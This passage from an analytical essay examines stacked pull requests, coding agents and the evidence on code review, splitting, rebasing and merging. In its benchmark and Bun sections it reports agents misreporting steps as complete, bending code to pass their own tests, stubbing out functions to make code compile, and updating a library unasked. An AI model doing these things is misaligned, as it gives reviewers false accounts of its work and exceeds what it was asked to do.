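The two time measures end at different points, so the increase from 49 to 56.1 percent doesn't necessarily mean that reviews slowed further. The newer data suggest that somewhat more of the extra code is becoming finished work. In the August version, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent in finished tasks, and the November estimate is slightly above that limit.

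The August version also has a figure for revisions. Before teams adopted agents, reviewers requested changes on about 13 percent of pull requests. Adoption raised this share by 12 percentage points, to roughly one in four, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026).

### Longer reviews without larger changes

Pipeline Mag also reports no significant change in the size of pull requests. If true, this is the most important result here for anyone considering stacks, but the article is labelled as written by AI, so the claim should be checked against the other estimates. If a firm writes 30 percent more lines and opens 23 percent more pull requests, the average pull request grows by a factor of 1.30/1.23, or about 6 percent. The November figures also give 6 percent. Dividing estimates of averages gives only a rough figure, but the growth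 in size is clearly too small to explain reviews that take 50 percent longer.

If size barely changed, it can't be the main reason reviews became slower. Pipeline Mag concludes that agents' drafts arrive less finished than people's did and need more repair. Splitting a draft doesn't repair it, so if the code that reads the product catalogue mishandles missing prices, somebody still has to find the mistake and send it back, whether the code is in a layer or a large pull request.

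Worse drafts also make stacks more expensive. Suppose each layer is as likely to need changes as an average pull request, and the layers are independent. In a four-layer stack, a correction to any of the lower three forces a cascading rebase. The chance of at least one such correction is:

```
13% of pull requests sent back     1 − 0.87³ = 34%
25% of pull requests sent back     1 − 0.75³ = 58%
```

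Real layers aren't independent, since one agent wrote them all from the same instructions. The calculation also doesn't estimate how hard each rebase would be. But it strengthens the case for GitHub's advice to review the bottom layer first, especially when the agent often needs correcting.

There are other explanations for the extra revisions. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the engineer's company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule lengthens the review of good code as well as bad, although bad code was the reason for this one. The engineer had only one senior colleague who could approve the work, and that colleague looked at it about once a week. Under those conditions, a stack could take far too long to approve. If the colleague reviewed one layer each time, four layers would take about a month.

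AI tools may have written some of the extra comments. About 80 percent of the firms had used AI review tools by March 2026, and those tools wrote 23.3 percent of review comments, according to Slashdot. If 100 comments became 135 and AI tools wrote 23.3 percent of the 135, people wrote about 104, so AI tools could account for nearly all of the increase. This calculation is rough because the 35 percent estimate may not include comments from bots, and the figures may cover different periods. The rise in requested revisions is harder to attribute to AI tools, because AI reviewers appeared on only 10.8 percent of pull requests.

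Splitting may also partly explain why pull requests stayed the same size. In the August version, firms opened 23 percent more pull requests without finishing significantly more tasks, and Chen and Stratton found no sign that the tasks had become longer. So each finished task probably involved more pull requests. Developers may have been dividing larger changes to keep each one a normal size, or they may have been opening pull requests that they later abandoned or had to fix with another. If they were already dividing changes, review slowed down anyway. None of these figures separates stacked pull requests from ordinary ones.

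Worse drafts don't necessarily lead to worse software. Woodruff reports that the November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and Jellyfish, describing a preliminary version, said that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. Woodruff thinks reviewers are catching the additional mistakes, and that this causes the delay. That is plausible, although many bugs are never recorded in Jira and serious ones can take months to appear. The agents in these data are also older than the current ones, which may write better drafts.

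### Where the waiting happens

The November version divides the delay into two parts. Pull requests wait 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer to start, and the active review then takes 58.5 percent longer, according to Woodruff. Small layers might shorten active review if people read them more efficiently, though di Biase's participants took about the same time whether or not the change was split. A reviewer may start a 200-line layer sooner than an 800-line pull request, but the stack puts four items in the queue instead of one. Their waits overlap if different people review the layers at the same time, but add up if each layer has to pass before the agent starts the next.

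Sending the layers to different people is difficult because reviewers are usually people who already know the code, as they were in 82.8 percent of the reviews in the November data. A stack can help if each layer covers code that a different person knows, as in GitHub's example. If only one person is an expert on the whole feature, all four layers have to wait for that person's review.

Making review more efficient could bring large gains. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that three generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180 percent, but projects by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. They attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity near zero means that more of one is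 of little use without more of the other.

A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. Let A be the amount of AI effort and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1, and suppose that they matter equally, which is an invented assumption:

```
output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A = 2, H = 1           output = 1.21
A unlimited, H = 1     output = 1.26
A = 2, H = 1.2         output = 1.42
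```

The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Doubling AI effort raises output by 21 percent, and adding more AI can never raise it by more than 26 percent. If AI effort doubled and people's effort also went 20 percent further, output would rise by 42 percent. Chen and Stratton's own simulation gives a similar result. Woodruff reports that in the November version, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding does.

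These calculations explain why companies want faster review, but they don't show that stacks provide it. Human effort, H, also includes deciding what to build, testing it with customers and releasing it, so a better way to read diffs would affect only part of H. A company can also shorten merge times by reading less of the code, so shorter merge times alone don't show that review has improved. NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear, it just changed its address* cites a 2026 report by Faros in which heavy use of AI was associated with 31 percent more pull requests merging without any human review.

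### Reviews also changed where nobody used agents

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived, and found that open-source reviews were becoming faster, less detailed and more permissive. Taken alone, this would suggest that reviewers became complacent and stopped reading carefully when they saw agents producing a lot of code.

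But Awan also followed 228 developers in projects with no agent activity, and their reviews changed in the same way. Subtracting one change from the other, as Chen and Stratton do, leaves little that can be attributed to agents. The clearest effect of agents was that descriptions became 76.8 percent longer. Developers also tested slightly more. The comparison is imperfect because someone in a project without visible agents could still have used AI privately, but it is a good reason not to blame agents for every hurried review.

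Awan found faster reviews and Chen and Stratton found slower ones, but the settings are very different. Companies can require senior approval and assign more people to review, while an open-source volunteer often reports to nobody. The results could both be true even of the same place, because difference-in-differences measures how much one group changed relative to another, not whether reviews became faster overall. If the average review fell from 10 hours to 6 at Firm B and from 10 to 9 at Firm A, agents would have added three hours even though reviews became faster at both firms.

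The same problem affects any team that judges stacks by its own history. Suppose a team starts stacking in October and its reviews are 20 percent faster by December. If reviews at similar teams also became 20 percent faster, stacking made no difference. GitHub's release gives researchers a chance to measure the effect of stacking properly, since teams are adopting stacks at different times, as they did with agents. Stacking changes the size and number of pull requests by definition, so researchers would have to compare whole features instead and count the defects that customers later found.

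## Tests of agents at splitting, rebasing and reviewing

An agent that uses stacked diffs has to build the stack and then keep it in order. Researchers have tested agents on several parts of this work, including splitting finished changes, building on their own earlier code and resolving conflicts. There doesn't seem to be a published test in which agents deliver the same feature both as a single change and as a stack. So nobody knows how much time, how many mistakes or how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) stacking adds overall.

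### Cutting up a finished change

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing how well a change can be split after it is written, in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*. They used five methods to divide each of 131 changes into an ordered series of commits. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had made the changes to Python projects, with a median of seven files and 350 added lines. A layer of a stack can be a single commit, so splitting a change into a stack raises much the same problems.

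Of the two simplest methods, one made a commit from each changed file and the other from each separate block of changed lines. Armchr and *Atomizer* (2026) use language models to group edits by purpose. RucTangle, built by Jiang and colleagues, also uses a language model to group and order the edits, but it then applies the groups one by one and checks after each whether the project's tests still load. If they don't, it tries another order. If that fails, it sends the error back to the model for up to two revisions, and as a last resort it merges neighbouring groups until the tests load.

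A case like this one, simplified from their paper, shows why the check is useful:

```
-BACKENDS = {"local": LocalStore}
+BACKENDS = {"sqlite": SqliteStore}
-DEFAULT = "local"
+DEFAULT = "sqlite"
```

When the program starts, it looks up the default in the list of backends. If an agent puts the two edits in separate layers, the default isn't in the list when only the lower layer is applied, whichever edit comes first. The program then can't start, so the edits have to share a layer.

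| Method | Changes rebuilt exactly, out of 131 | Series in which every version loads | Average number of commits | Tests that broke along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | 131 | 72.5% | 11.2 | 20.9% |
| One commit per block | 131 | 62.6% | 29.7 | 32.4% |
| Armchr | 126 | 79.4% | 6.5 | 16.4% |
| *Atomizer* | 126 | 73.8% | 7.5 | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | 131 | 100% | 8.6 | 1.7% |

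RucTangle's perfect score for loading is partly guaranteed by its design, since merging groups always works eventually if the complete change loads. But only one of the 131 changes ended up as a single commit. Loading is also a weak check, because a version can load its tests and then fail them. The last column is more informative because it counts tests that pass on the finished code but went from passing to failing at some point in the series. Even RucTangle broke a few, so a team that wants every layer to work still has to run the tests on each one.

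Using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RucTangle took an average of 276 seconds per change and generated about 12,000 tokens, not counting the tokens the model read, which are usually the larger part for agents. At the pace Knaisoma recommends, a person would need one to two hours to review a change of this size. Five minutes of splitting adds little to that, and seems worthwhile if it helps the reviewer at all. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether it does, and say this remains to be evaluated.

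### Do the cuts fall in sensible places?

A series can load at every step and still divide the work badly. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) tests how well agents divide work, using 800 real cases from 10 Python projects in which a developer had made several commits. Agents received all the edits as one change and had to recover the original commits. Nearly all of their series could reproduce the finished code, but how well they grouped the edits varied widely. Agents running GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 did better than a strong file-based rule, while those running MiniMax and Kimi models mostly grouped edits by their location in the project.

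Two errors kept recurring. One was grouping edits because they were in the same file. The other was "support-hunk drift", which seems to mean putting small supporting edits in a different commit from the work they support. In the shopping assistant, the first error would be easy to make with the file that draws the chat window, since it changes once for the search API and again for the product cards.

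Artificial test cases were much easier than real ones, which matters because many older results are based on artificial cases. *Atomizer*, for example, used 1,612 C# changes that researchers made by combining two or three single-purpose commits. It scored 57 percent on the harder of its two accuracy measures, compared with 50.5 percent for the best earlier method.

Microsoft's 2015 tool scored only 11 percent on the same measure, although most developers who examined its splits had approved of them. The two tests used different code, but the gap suggests that agreement with the original commits is a harsh standard. A change can often be split in more than one reasonable way, any of which would serve a reviewer.

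Agents have also improved at this quickly. In May 2025, *GitGoodBench* (Lindenbauer, Bogomolov and Zharov, 2025) tested GPT-4o on turning a disorganised set of changes into a series of commits. Another model compared each result with the developer's own series and preferred GPT-4o's in 23 percent of cases. With only an ordinary command line, GPT-4o made no meaningful progress, partly because it struggled with Git commands that wait for a person's input. GitHub's skill now steers agents away from those commands.

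### Finding a fault later

Splitting may also help agents repair broken changes, a benefit separate from the first review. Jiang and colleagues collected 453 agent-written changes that had broken tests and asked other agents to repair them. Some agents received only the broken code, while others also received RucTangle's series of commits and the name of the commit that Git's bisect command had identified as the likely cause.

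| Repairing model | Repaired without the series | Repaired with the series |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| Nemotron | 30.8% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% |

A repair counted only if it fixed every broken test without breaking another. The models that did worst without help gained the most, so stronger agents may benefit less from the history. Four of the six models had only 150 attempts per condition, and for GPT-6-Luna the difference was two repairs. Some of the gain may come from bisect, since Jiang and colleagues didn't test the series without it.

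They also merged commits at random to halve the length of each series, and one model's success rate fell from 34.9 to 31.8 percent. The drop suggests that smaller pieces may help, but with 450 attempts in each condition, a three-point gap could easily be chance.

Descriptions could also do harm. In one project, an agent had deleted code that added line breaks to the program's help text, which broke eight tests. The model that split the change described the line breaks as redundant in its commit message. A repairing agent later found the deletion and repeatedly proposed restoring the code, but it kept returning to the message and considering whether the tests were wrong. It ran out of steps without changing anything. A confident description could also mislead a person reviewing a layer, which is a good reason to follow Sellers and check the description against the diff.

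### Building on its own earlier code

When a split is planned in advance, the agent writes each layer on top of its own earlier code. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 dependent steps. In one project, the agent builds a program that runs Lua and then updates it for four later versions of the language, one after another. Hidden tests grade every step, and the agent continues from its own code even after failing a step.

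The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8 percent of individual steps but completed every step of a project in only 18.5 percent of attempts. These steps are far larger than the layers of a stack, as agents had two to four hours for each and a first step could require tens of thousands of lines. So the figures don't predict how often an agent would fail at a four-layer shopping feature.

Across all models, agents passed 70.2 percent of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1 percent of those that followed a failure. This fits GitHub's warning that a mistake in the bottom layer spreads to every layer above it. But some of the gap has other causes. Difficult projects and weak models produce runs of failures even if no error carries over, and most of the hidden tests recheck earlier behaviour, so one unrepaired fault can make several steps fail. Separating these causes would require starting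 each step from correct code, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work.

Nobody corrected the agents' code between steps, as a reviewer would when checking the bottom layer before the agent continues. If even part of the gap comes from inherited mistakes, that review is probably the most valuable one in the stack.

The agents' own reports were unreliable. Steps that an agent declared complete without mentioning a problem still failed the hidden tests 57 percent of the time, or 26 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. This was partly because agents often checked their work with tests they had written. While working on a mail program, Qwen 3.8 Max put a command's arguments in the wrong order to match its own test, even though the official specification was among its files.

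Successful agents more often checked their work against an independent reference. In one project, GPT-6 Astra updated a software library without being asked, and two web requests began going to the wrong place. In another attempt, the agent made the same update, compared the program with the original, noticed the difference and undid the update. The original branch can serve as the reference when a finished change is split, but somebody has to supply one when the split is planned in advance.

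Smaller tasks also get harder later in a chain. In *ChainSWE* (2026), agents tried to fix up to five dependent bugs in the same code, and the success rate per bug fell by as much as 70 percent at the deepest positions. Keeping the history of previous fixes helped only slightly. Summarising that history, or handing the editing to a subordinate agent, made the decline worse. GitHub's example uses different agents for different layers, which may have the same drawback unless each agent carefully reads the code beneath its layer. *ChainSWE* may count some failures unfairly, because later tests can require behaviour that no earlier bug report mentioned.

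Not every feature produces such a chain. *FeatureArc* (2026), another test of this kind, first tried to create its tasks by splitting single feature requests into stages. The stages depended on each other so weakly that they behaved like separate tasks, which made them unsuitable for the test. Weak dependence would help a reviewer, though, because weakly connected parts can often go into independent pull requests with no cascading rebases. The paper mentions this result only in passing, so it's hard to know how far it applies.

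In all three tests, the agents received predefined steps. None of the tests measured whether an agent can choose good boundaries before it writes the code, or how many tokens and how much developer time that planning takes. So there is much better evidence about the effort of splitting a change after it is written than about the planned splits that GitHub and Sellers prefer.

### Missing lines and misplaced fixes

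The simplest reassembly error is losing part of the change. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, Armchr and *Atomizer* each failed to rebuild 5 of the 131 changes. The final-state check catches every such failure, as well as a line that an agent adds twice by mistake.

However, the check can't detect code that enters in one layer and leaves in a higher one. Suppose the agent puts a list of sample products into the search API's layer so that it has something to test with, then deletes it in the chat layer. The finished code is right. But if the team merges only the first two layers this week, customers can search for products that don't exist. Counting lines gives a clue:

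```
original change                     1,600 lines added
sum of the four layers              1,630 lines added
```

Thirty lines appear in one layer and then disappear. They may be harmless, since a file that belongs to two layers sometimes needs an intermediate version, but someone should check them. RucTangle avoids the problem by requiring each edit in the original change to belong to exactly one commit.

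An agent can also make a correct fix in the wrong layer, which GitHub warns can cause errors further up the stack. If the agent repairs the catalogue's price handling in the product cards' layer and the catalogue merges first, the fault still reaches customers. A fix placed too low in the stack may call code that only a higher layer adds.

The final-state check misses both mistakes, but two other checks can catch them. Running each layer's tests on that layer exposes a fix that is too low, and it exposes one that is too high if there is a test for the fault. Comparing the files that a layer changes with the files its plan allows takes seconds, and would flag an edit to the catalogue in a layer that is supposed to contain only cards:

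```
git diff --name-only feat/chat-grounding feat/grounded-ui
```

### Conflicts during a cascading rebase

Suppose a reviewer asks that the catalogue leave out products without a price, and the agent adds a function called `priced` that removes them. The chat layer had already changed the same line to return no more than ten products:

```
old line                          return products
catalogue layer after the fix     return priced(products)
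chat layer's version              return products[:10]
correct combination               return priced(products)[:10]
```

During the rebase, Git reports a conflict that the agent has to resolve. If the agent keeps only the chat layer's version, it undoes the fix. Nobody who reads the catalogue's diff would notice, because the catalogue's own layer is still correct. A subtler mistake is to write `priced(products[:10])`, which includes both edits but picks ten products before removing the ones without a price, so a customer might see only seven.

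*Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) tested language models on 7,938 real merge conflicts from GitHub projects in 11 programming languages. Each prompt included the conflicting versions, the original they came from and up to 20 lines on either side of the conflict. The instructions allowed the model to leave a conflict alone if it was unsure. An answer counted as correct if it matched the developer's solution apart from comments and formatting.

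| Model | Matched the developer | Different code | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 42.1% | 5.3% |
| o3 Pro | 45.1% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.8% | 34.5% | 20.4% |
| Grok 4 | 31.7% | 20.9% | 47.3% |

Schesch and Ernst argue that a wrong resolution is worse than none, because a developer can see an unresolved conflict but may not notice a wrong resolution. If a correct resolution scores +1 and a wrong one scores −2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which resolved the most conflicts correctly, gets about −32 per 100 conflicts, while Grok 4, which left nearly half of them unresolved, gets about −10.

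These scores make agents look worse than they are. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones are much stronger. Some of the "different code" probably worked as well as the developer's version. An agent that rebases its own stack also has far more information than a model with 40 lines of context. It can read every layer, look up the review comment that led to the fix and run the tests.

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) notes that a traditional merge tool leaves a conflict in place when it can't resolve it, while a language model will almost always produce an answer. This doesn't matter for many conflicts because they are easy to resolve. According to earlier research cited in *LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* (2026), 87 percent of resolutions use only lines that already exist in one of the two versions. The shop's conflict needs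 a line that is in neither version, so its resolution belongs to the other 13 percent. The same paper found that the language-model tool it tested could return a truncated or empty answer when the input was large.

The best protection is a test in the same layer as the fix. Every higher layer contains that test too, so if the agent loses the fix while rebasing the chat, CI fails on the chat's pull request. This is another reason to follow Sellers's rule of keeping tests with the code they cover. A test at the top of the stack would also fail, but it wouldn't show which layer lost the fix. When there is no test, a developer can still use `range-diff` to look for lost edits. A developer can also tell the agent that if it can't explain what both edits were for, it should abort the rebase and ask.

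### Approvals of code that has since changed

An approval applies to a particular version of the code, and working in a stack constantly creates new versions. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes in unusual detail what can happen as a result. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London company that builds software for credit funds, and directs many agents that act through Manji's own GitHub account.

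On 14 October 2026, the company had a stack of eight pull requests that changed the look of its website. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged the upper seven from the top down, each into the branch below it, in 58 seconds. The problem arises at the second merge:

```
merge 8 into 7     7 now contains 8's code, and its approval is out of date
merge 7 into 6     6 now contains 7 and 8, and its approval is out of date
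...
merge 2 into 1     1 now contains the whole change
```

Six of the seven merges relied on approvals of older versions. The tests for the new versions all passed, but they started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, too late to stop them. Nothing blocked the agent because the company's rules covered only main and the production branch, not the working branches in between.

The rules did apply to the last step. When the combined change reached the bottom pull request, GitHub cancelled the old approval, the engineer approved again, the tests ran and the change was merged, so no unapproved code entered main. But the final approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, the kind of review a stack is supposed to prevent. Manji points out that no record can show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as its parts.

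A team can catch an outdated approval by comparing the commit that the reviewer approved with the commit that is about to merge. The tests must also have finished on the commit that is about to merge. Manji ran this comparison on all 786 pull requests that the company merged in twelve weeks, using about a thousand requests to GitHub's records, so a team could easily automate it. GitHub's own stacks should prevent this accident because they apply main's rules to every layer. A chain of branches that an agent sets up by hand lacks this protection unless the team extends its rules to those branches.

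The program that does the check has to read the right record. On 1 October, a script at the same company merged four pull requests as passing because it read a summary status instead of the result of the required test. Three had failed the test, and the test hadn't started for the fourth.

Strict approval rules led GitHub to cancel 106 approvals on 84 of the company's 332 pull requests (about one in four) from 28 September to 16 October. New commits on top of the approved code caused only 26 of the cancellations. Another 29 happened because somebody merged main into the branch to update it, and 51 because the branch's history was rewritten, for example by a rebase. These figures cover all the company's pull requests. A stack would probably lose approvals more often, because one fix at the bottom rewrites every layer above.

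One engineer told Manji that approving again took almost no effort when the diff hadn't changed. That also means the second approval adds little. After a fix in a lower layer, it is useful for the reviewer to check whether the unchanged diff above it relied on the old behaviour.

According to GitHub's tutorial, rebasing from the website can also make it unclear who did what, because the rebase lists whoever clicked the button as the committer.

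### Lower layers that merge alone

GitHub suggests letting each layer merge automatically once it is approved and passes its tests, without waiting for the rest of the stack. A merge queue can have a similar effect. If the queue rejects a layer, GitHub also removes every layer above it, but the layers below can still merge into main.

Suppose the shop's old product pages contain their own copies of the prices. One layer moves all price updates into the new catalogue, and the next makes the old pages read from it. The first layer merges, but the reviewer of the second is away for a week. During that week the old pages show outdated prices, even though the program starts, every test passes and no reviewer has made a mistake.

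Testing every layer separately catches the crude version of this error, a lower layer that doesn't work at all. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest how common such layers would be without that check. In 27.5 percent of their cases, splitting by file left at least one version that couldn't load its tests. Tests won't reveal the outdated prices, though, unless somebody has thought to test that situation. The plan should record, for each layer, whether customers can safely use the program with only that layer and the ones below it. If they can't, the team can switch off automatic merging and merge the layer together with the one it needs.

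### AI reviewers and the whole stack

An AI reviewer could read all four layers at once while each person reads one. If it reliably found the interactions between layers, the main disadvantage of stacking would be much smaller.

Published tests don't appear to show how AI reviewers' performance changes with the size of the diff. The evidence on how much context they should see beyond the diff is better but mixed. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) gave eight models 350 real pull requests and counted how many of the problems raised by human reviewers the models also found. With only the diff, the models found 15 to 31 percent. All eight did worse when they could also see the contents of the changed files, and worse again with wider context from the project.

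That is discouraging for anyone who plans to give an AI reviewer the whole stack, but the test has two limitations. Models were scored on whether they raised the same points as human reviewers, so a model would get no credit for finding an interaction that the humans missed because they read only the diff. The extra context was also mostly existing code, which is different from the other layers of a feature.

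In *BulkPR-Bench*, Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well six models handle interactions between pull requests. They wrote 581 small pull requests for 18 real projects and arranged them in queues of 32 or 33. Some pull requests conflicted with each other, some needed another to be merged first, and some were safe to merge only as a group. Depending on the project, the tests that the models could run did not reveal 12 to 42 percent of these relations. The models had to work out the relations and merge as many pull requests as they safely could.

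The models identified 35 to 58 percent of the relations, weighted by importance. Of the 324 runs, 226 ended with an unsafe merge and only eight handled the whole queue perfectly. On groups with a relation that the visible tests couldn't reveal, the best model scored 32 out of 100. An example of such a relation would be the price printed in dollars instead of cents.

All six models scored higher when they received the pull requests 32 at a time instead of one at a time, and four of them gained at least 11.7 points out of 100. Xiong and colleagues caution that the larger batches also changed when the models got feedback and could revise their decisions, so the gain isn't purely from seeing more pull requests at once. Still, this is the closest available evidence that an AI reviewer does better when it sees several related changes together than when it sees only one.

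The models had more trouble finding the relations than acting on them. They respected at least 98 percent of the checkable relations they had written down. When Xiong and colleagues gave them the correct list, their scores rose by 22 to 50 points, and the highest reached 99.

A stack should be easier to check than these queues. Four layers have 6 pairs to compare, while 32 pull requests have 496. The order of the layers also shows which can depend on which. Current models are stronger than the ones in this test, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. A team that wants an AI reviewer to look for interactions should give it the combined diff and a written list of what each layer expects from the ones below, such as "price is in cents". The agent that wrote the layers can draft the list, but a person should check it, because a wrong unit would mislead the AI reviewer just as the commit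 message about redundant line breaks misled the repairing agent.

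## What companies report about splitting and its alternatives

Companies that use stacks have published little about the results. GitHub quotes four satisfied users in its notice of the July preview. Tim Neutkens, who leads the Next.js web framework at Vercel, says his team used stacks for a few months and found its pull requests easier to review. Andy Merryman, the chief technology officer of TED, says that AI tools had made pull requests too large for reviewers, and that stacks make reviews faster and more accurate. An engineer at WHOOP says that reviewers can now follow a big change, and John Resig, who created the jQuery library, was delighted to merge five layers at once.

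GitHub chose these statements to promote the feature. They show that some experienced developers like stacks, but none of the four includes a number or a drawback. Only Merryman claims that reviews became more accurate, without explaining how TED could tell. Di Biase's participants also liked having the change in two parts, but they found no more defects than those who reviewed it whole.

### Google's divided migrations

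Google has published much more detail about dividing changes, though for a different kind of work. It keeps most of its code in one repository, and each team owns part of it. A migration, such as moving every team to a newer version of a library, can affect thousands of files. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers now do this with a language model. An engineer finds the places that need to change, the model edits them, and a tool builds the code and runs its tests. The engineer then divides the result into smaller changes and sends each one to the people who own that code. For some migrations, Google's internal system for large-scale changes divides the result instead.

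Google is converting ID numbers in its advertising systems from 32 to 64 bits because the 32-bit IDs, which can't go above 2,147,483,647, were in danger of running out. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that three developers carried out 39 of these conversions in twelve months. They merged 595 changes containing 93,574 edits, and an LLM produced 74.45 percent of the changes and 69.46 percent of the edits. An edit seems to be roughly one altered character, since the paper counts replacing `int` with `long` as four edits. If so, the average change altered only about 157 characters.

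Much of this work doesn't need a stack. Java lets a 64-bit variable hold a 32-bit number, so many parts of the program can switch to the larger size in any order before the ID itself does. Each part's owners can approve their change without waiting for another team.

Even here, a mistake can depend on two distant lines. Ziftci and colleagues give the example of a toy shop whose program checks the first bit of a toy's ID to learn when the toy was made. The position of that bit depends on the size of the ID:

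```
32-bit ID     firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31)
64-bit ID     firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 63)
```

If nobody changes the 31, the program still compiles but checks the wrong bit. As with the price in cents, the line looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the ID has grown. Google has the model use IDs above 10 billion in the tests, so that code still assuming 32 bits is more likely to fail.

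The tool also rejects many bad edits before a person sees them. It starts with quick checks, such as whether the model changed anything besides spacing, then asks the model whether the edit was necessary, and finally builds the code and runs the tests. It tries each file three times because the model's answers vary. Nikolov and colleagues report that in most cases an engineer still had to undo at least some of the model's edits because they were wrong or unnecessary.

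The developers estimated that the tool halved the total time compared with earlier manual migrations. That estimate may be too high, because nobody timed the same migration both with the tool and by hand, and Google had already defined success as a saving of at least 50 percent. The estimate also covers finding, editing, reviewing and releasing the code, so it can't show how much dividing the changes contributed.

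A second migration shows more clearly that dividing a change only shares the reading among more people. Google moved 5,359 test files to a newer version of the JUnit testing library in three months, changing more than 149,000 lines. Reviewers were the bottleneck even though the system had divided the work among the files' owners, and the engineers limited how many changes they produced each week. At the 200 to 400 lines an hour that Knaisoma recommends, reading 149,000 lines would take 370 to 745 hours, though people can probably read such repetitive edits faster.

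The migration most like a stack replaced an old library for handling dates and times, called Joda. Its types pass between different parts of the program, so changing one part affects the parts that call it. A single giant change was impossible to review, and some teams had no reviewers available. The engineers therefore converted one group of files at a time and put conversion functions at the boundary. In a shop, this might look as follows:

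```
delivery code, converted         estimate(order) returns a new-style time
checkout code, not converted     toOldStyle(estimate(order))
```

Somebody has to delete `toOldStyle` once the checkout code has moved too. To limit the number of such boundaries, the engineers used a map of which files refer to which and tried to convert closely connected files together.

Team leads estimated that the tool cut the time spent on small groups of files by about 89 percent. For very large groups, engineers had to order the changes carefully and coordinate with reviewers, which Nikolov and colleagues list among their unsolved problems. Google's evidence is therefore stronger for pieces that hardly depend on each other than for the dependent pieces that need a stack. Google employees wrote both papers, and the tool uses Google's own Gemini model, although Nikolov and colleagues acknowledge that they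 have no comparison with other methods.

### Bun's million-line merge

Jarred Sumner faced a similar choice and decided not to divide the change. He created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and wrote most of it in the programming language Zig. Bun had recurring memory faults, many of which the compiler for another language, Rust, can detect. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May. The result was merged as one change that added 1,009,272 lines.

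Sumner isn't neutral, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and he was demonstrating an unreleased Anthropic model.

He did everything at once because an incremental rewrite adds temporary code that somebody has to delete later. Google accepted such temporary code in the Joda migration because it had to fit the work around many teams. Bun has one small team, which could replace the whole program in a single step.

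A stack would hardly have been practical anyway, because the port would have needed about 2,500 layers of 400 lines each. Reading it at Knaisoma's pace would take one person 2,500 to 5,000 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

The agents divided the work among themselves, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and made 6,502 commits. But no person approved the pieces one at a time. Several other checks replaced a full human reading.

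Before translating the code, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each piece of the port, one copy of Claude wrote the code and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the diff, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they noticed that the new code released memory while another library was still using it.

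Sumner also watched for recurring mistakes and corrected the agents' instructions instead of individual lines of code. For instance, when he asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within a few hours the problem stopped.

The most important check was Bun's test suite, which makes almost 1.4 million separate checks on Linux. The suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. In the first full runs, 972 test files had failures. Two days later, only 23 still failed. Sumner confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests, and he read much of the new code beside the old. He merged it once everything passed on six platforms, but did not immediately release it as a finished version.

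By July, the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and it had fixed them all. It also counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new one had fixed. Most of the new faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one, simplified:

```
Zig     assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust    debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
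```

The Zig line always adds the file to a list before checking the result. The Rust compiler removes the entire translated line from the version that users receive, so the file is never added to the list. A person comparing the two lines could easily approve the translation, however small the diff.

Another fault is more relevant to stacks. An agent used 64 as a placeholder for a value that was 2,048 in the original, and commented that a later phase would supply the right number. The placeholder was still there after the merge. It reduced the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. The same thing could happen in a stack if an agent leaves something in a lower layer to finish in a higher one and then forgets it. Searching the finished code for such comments would be an easy precaution.

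Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), objected to Sumner's confidence in the tests in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He asked why the tests had missed so many bugs in the old version if they were good enough to justify merging a million unreviewed lines. Kelley is an interested party too, since Bun abandoned his language and used to donate $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation.

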